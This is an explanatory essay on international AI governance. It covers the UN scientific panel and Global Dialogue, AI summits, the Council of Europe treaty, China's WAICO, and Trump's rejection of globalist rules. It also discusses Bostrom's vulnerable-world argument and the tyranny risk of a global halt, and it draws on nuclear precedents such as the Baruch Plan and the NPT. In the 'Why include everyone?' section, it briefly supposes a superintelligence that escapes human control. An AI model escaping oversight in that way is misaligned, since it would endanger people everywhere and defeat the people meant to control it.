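The UN General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a regular conference on AI, and resolution 79/325 set their terms eleven months later. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026. According to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, the panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI and concluded that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) adds that more than 40 sets of AI rules and ethical guidelines exist, but hardly anyone has tested whether they work.

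Governments discussed the report in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can give orders. Bengio, who co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, said before the meeting that the world lacked the right tools to govern AI, nationally or internationally (allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*).

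Governments have also held AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The United States and China both signed a declaration there that AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. No one can enforce the promise. Government testing institutes from the United States, Britain, Japan and several other countries formed a network in 2024 to compare methods and run joint tests, but China isn't a member.

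The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty aims to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't limit how capable a model may be. The EU, the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan have all signed it. But Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that it wasn't yet in force in September 2026. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and only the EU had ratified it. Once the treaty takes effect, a conference of its members will interpret it and monitor how they carry it out, but the conference won't be a court and won't be able to impose sanctions.

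China has founded a rival institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and ten African states, signed its founding agreement on 16 July (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). It now has 38 founding members, and in November China became the first to ratify (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*). Russia accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November (Klerk, a Russian business site).

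The most detailed account of its rules is by Anna Sytnik (2026), a Russian analyst writing in the newspaper Kommersant. Each member has one vote. The council tries to reach consensus and, if it can't, decides by a two-thirds majority, so 26 of the 38 founders could outvote China. But the agreement sets no limit on the share of funding one donor may provide and creates no permanent scientific body. Members must settle disputes by negotiation, because no arbitrator can impose a decision. The organisation deals only with civilian AI.

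WAICO seems likely to focus on sharing AI. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 training places and offered 30 of them a weather-warning system. Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) describes WAICO as mostly a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. She adds that some leading Chinese models are easier to misuse than comparable Western ones, so WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged better testing. But Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 thinks China will use it to make its own approach seem normal, including state control of information.

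| Body | United States | China | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Members don't represent governments | Members don't represent governments | Publish assessments |
| UN Global Dialogue | May attend | May attend | Host discussions |
| AI summits | Takes part | Takes part | Issue voluntary declarations |
| Network of AI institutes | Member | Not a member | Compare and run tests |
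| Council of Europe convention | Signed, not ratified | Not a signatory | Bind members, once it is in force |
| WAICO | Not a member | Founder and host | Run projects and coordinate standards |

### Why include everyone?

About four in five people live outside the United States and China, and a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger them just as much. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that "every nation needs a seat at the table," according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). People may also be more willing to obey rules that their own government helped write.

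However, giving every government a seat wouldn't give every person an equal say. If each state has one vote, Tuvalu's ten thousand people count as much as India's 1.4 billion, and some of the governments voting never won a free election. A body could weight votes by population, but then India and China would together have over a third of the votes.

A global body could also cover every developer. Mistral would have no reason to complain that American and Chinese inspectors were reading its code for their own governments' benefit, because the inspectors would work for an agency in which France had a say. Countries that supply the chip industry could take part from the start. But some countries might not join, even if membership were open to all. WAICO has no members from the G7 or the EU, and India has stayed out. A body that tried to satisfy everyone might also end up with rules too weak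 to be useful.

A third advantage is that a global institution may survive a quarrel between its two strongest members. The INF Treaty between Washington and Moscow ended in 2019 when relations broke down. By contrast, the IAEA has operated since the early Cold War, and American and Soviet scientists worked through the World Health Organization to eradicate smallpox during the Cold War. IAEA inspectors also kept working in Iran after the United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran cut back their access in 2021 and suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in 2025. So an institution can keep working for some years after a deal fails, but it can't force a government to let inspectors in.

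### Slow and easy to block

Critics say global institutions can't keep up with AI. The UN panel produced its first report 21 months after the General Assembly decided to create it. At the rate METR estimated, the length of tasks AI can complete would have doubled about seven times over that period.

Bilateral talks haven't been faster, though. The United States and China held their second session on AI 28 months after their first. Governments can also act quickly through global treaties when they want to. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. Every UN member has since joined. But manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and the United States, one of the largest producers, wanted the treaty. Frontier AI has no such substitute, and the United States doesn't want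 to halt its development.

Vetoes are a harder problem. UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* says that the consensus rule has always slowed progress, and that the 2025 sessions improved a draft text without settling what to ban. WAICO's two-thirds rule would remove the veto, but a great power that loses a vote may ignore the result.

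Countries can also decline to sign, as some did at the summits on military AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* says more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed the text of the 2024 Seoul summit. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed, and the United States and China both refused, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Dutch defence minister said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma".

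The World Trade Organization (WTO) is another common warning, and mtslive's blog post *America First* uses it to show how dysfunctional cooperation among many countries can become. The trade talks the WTO began in 2001 never reached their main goals, and since 2019 it has had no working appeals court. But the court stopped working because the United States blocked new judges, so that failure had less to do with the number of members than with the resistance of the strongest one. A treaty with only two members would be even more exposed to such resistance. mtslive also accepts that a US-China treaty would have its own difficulties.

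### Trump at the APEC summit

The United States, the strongest member, is openly hostile to global rules for AI. On 19 November 2026 Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in Shenzhen that the country opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. "We won't allow that to happen, frankly," he added, according to Anews' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he called AI "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed careful management.

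Trump may still be open to some kinds of agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, according to China's foreign ministry, he also called for cooperation on "super intelligence" when he met Xi. He seems to object much more to rules written by many countries than to deals he can negotiate himself.

Supporters of global governance can reply that President Trump's term ends in January 2029 and that a new institution would take years to build. Other countries could start without the United States, as they did with the International Criminal Court. But the court has never had power over a country as strong as the United States, and a global AI body that couldn't bind American companies would leave out most frontier developers. Waiting for another president would also be risky if superintelligence could arrive before 2029.

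### Could a body that strong become a tyranny?

Some people fear that global governance would concentrate too much power. A body able to stop anyone from building superintelligence would have to monitor and forbid a great deal, and nobody outside it could resist if it turned oppressive.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the dilemma in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one mainly by luck. Nuclear weapons need materials that are very hard to produce, but physics might have allowed anyone to make a bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, a few people among billions would have used one, and cities could not have survived.

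He hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually discover something that makes devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world where states can't reliably prevent crimes, no authority can solve global coordination problems, and people have many different motives, with a few willing to destroy everything. Superintelligence could be a black ball in two ways. If methods improved until anyone could train a superintelligence at home, it would resemble the homemade bomb. Until then, states might race to build it even though all of them would be safer if none did.

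Bostrom considers four remedies: holding back technology, changing people's motives, very effective preventive policing, and strong global governance. He doubts the world could rely on the first two. Policing would deal with dangerous individuals, and global governance with dangerous rivalries between states. As an extreme example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI watches for suspicious behaviour and alerts human officers. He doesn't recommend building this now and warns that it could make despotism permanent. Even an unused system would be dangerous, because someone could switch it on.

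Critics think he underrates this danger. The economist Bryan Caplan had already argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that outsiders help bring down totalitarian states by showing their subjects a better way to live, and a world government would have no outsiders. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the school of thought Bostrom helped found advocates dangerous ways to prevent catastrophe. Governments also invented nuclear weapons and ran the largest germ-warfare programmes, so giving them more power is a questionable way to guard against such threats.

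Scher and colleagues, like other supporters of a global halt, answer that an unregulated race would concentrate power more. If alignment succeeds, whoever controls the first superintelligence could rule without the obedience of soldiers, officials or taxpayers, who have restrained past dictators. An international agency would at least have many governments watching it.

Whether a global body is worth the risk of dictatorship depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction and on how bad dictatorship would be by comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that a race has a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 5% chance of producing a permanent dictatorship, and that a global body would cut the chance of extinction to 2%. If permanent dictatorship is as bad as extinction, the body is worth having as long as it keeps the chance of dictatorship below 13%. If dictatorship is half as bad,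 the limit is 21%. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely should accept much less extra risk of dictatorship. If a race has only a 1% chance of causing extinction and the body would cut that to 0.2%, the limit is 5.8%, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad.

The body's powers might also be much narrower than those Bostrom imagines. An agency that monitored large groups of AI chips would deal mostly with companies and wouldn't need to monitor private conversations. It could have inspectors but no army, and its members could require a new vote every few years to keep it running. Vetoes would make the agency harder to capture, though they would also slow it down, as they do other global institutions.

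Those limits may not last. As better methods let people train dangerous models on fewer chips, the agency would have to monitor smaller groups of chips, perhaps as small as 16 H100s within about ten years on the figures used earlier. Unless researchers had solved alignment or found a good defence by then, governments would have to choose between much more intrusive surveillance and letting the halt fail. People who fear tyranny therefore have a good reason to want any halt to be short and used for safety research.

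### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That March, a committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or manage every mine and plant in the world that could be used to make a bomb. The committee didn't think inspections alone would work, because civilian and military nuclear work look alike through much of the process. If the Authority alone were allowed to run enrichment plants, the existence of any other enrichment plant would prove a violation.

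Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the UN in June. He added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working, so Moscow would have had to open its territory and stop its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Soviet Union proposed that governments ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss controls afterwards. The Americans would then have disarmed without knowing whether Moscow was building bombs.

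The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Historians still disagree about whether either government really wanted a deal.

The plan was the most ambitious proposal for global control of a technology that any leading power has made. It had wide support but failed because two governments couldn't agree on who should give up what first. An AI authority would face the same dispute. China would object to accepting inspectors while American companies kept their more capable models and larger stock of chips, and the United States would object to giving up its lead before inspectors had searched China.

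### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) went much better. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967. The treaty opened for signature the next year and took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

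Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because both superpowers also pressed their allies not to build bombs and protected them, so those allies had less need for their own.

The two superpowers easily agreed that they didn't want more nuclear states. The NPT didn't require them to give up any particular weapon by any particular date, and many other members still resent that. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for a US-China effort to keep dangerous AI from spreading to other countries, but a poor one for a halt, which would restrict the US and China most.

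Other countries did influence the treaty. Ireland had campaigned for one since 1958, and countries without nuclear weapons insisted on the promises about peaceful technology and disarmament. But they have had much less success without the nuclear-armed states. More than 70 countries have joined a 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has signed it, and no one has dismantled a weapon because of it.

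So global regimes have depended on agreement between the leading powers, but those powers have also needed the regimes. American and Soviet officials could not have inspected Swedish or Brazilian reactors for fifty years without causing lasting resentment, but inspectors from an international agency could.

### Which should come first?

Scher and colleagues would begin with the United States and China and bring in other countries later. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also began with a few powers. After years of inconclusive talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators settled the text in Moscow in under two weeks, and more than 100 other countries then signed. France and China refused and went on testing in the atmosphere for years. Ho and colleagues also think that small groups of leading states may have to deal with urgent risks first, but warn that other countries may be harder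 to enlist later because the founders will already have set the terms.

A global-first approach would begin with work that doesn't require any government to give up much, such as scientific reports, shared definitions and testing standards. International standards may suit both Washington and Beijing, because each could accept them without seeming to give in to the other. However, standards and reports won't stop anyone from training a superintelligence while governments negotiate stricter rules.

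*Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a path that starts with national laws. An international agency would then harmonize and monitor those laws, and chip-producing countries would sell advanced chips only to states the agency had certified. According to the paper, this will probably take "years or decades", though governments have already taken the first steps. Each stage would be useful even if the next one never came, but the pace is a serious drawback for anyone who expects superintelligence soon.

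Governments could also pursue both kinds of agreement at once. The US and China would negotiate limits on their own frontier models, while the UN panel assessed the evidence and the chipmaking countries discussed how to track exports. For example, many countries could help define an "AI incident", and the US and China could use that definition for their hotline.

Rivalry between American and Chinese institutions would make a global agreement harder to reach. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and then became a founder of the Chinese-led WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries could lose their place in the American system if they also join the Chinese one. If Washington carries out that threat, many countries will have to choose a side before anyone offers them a global agreement.
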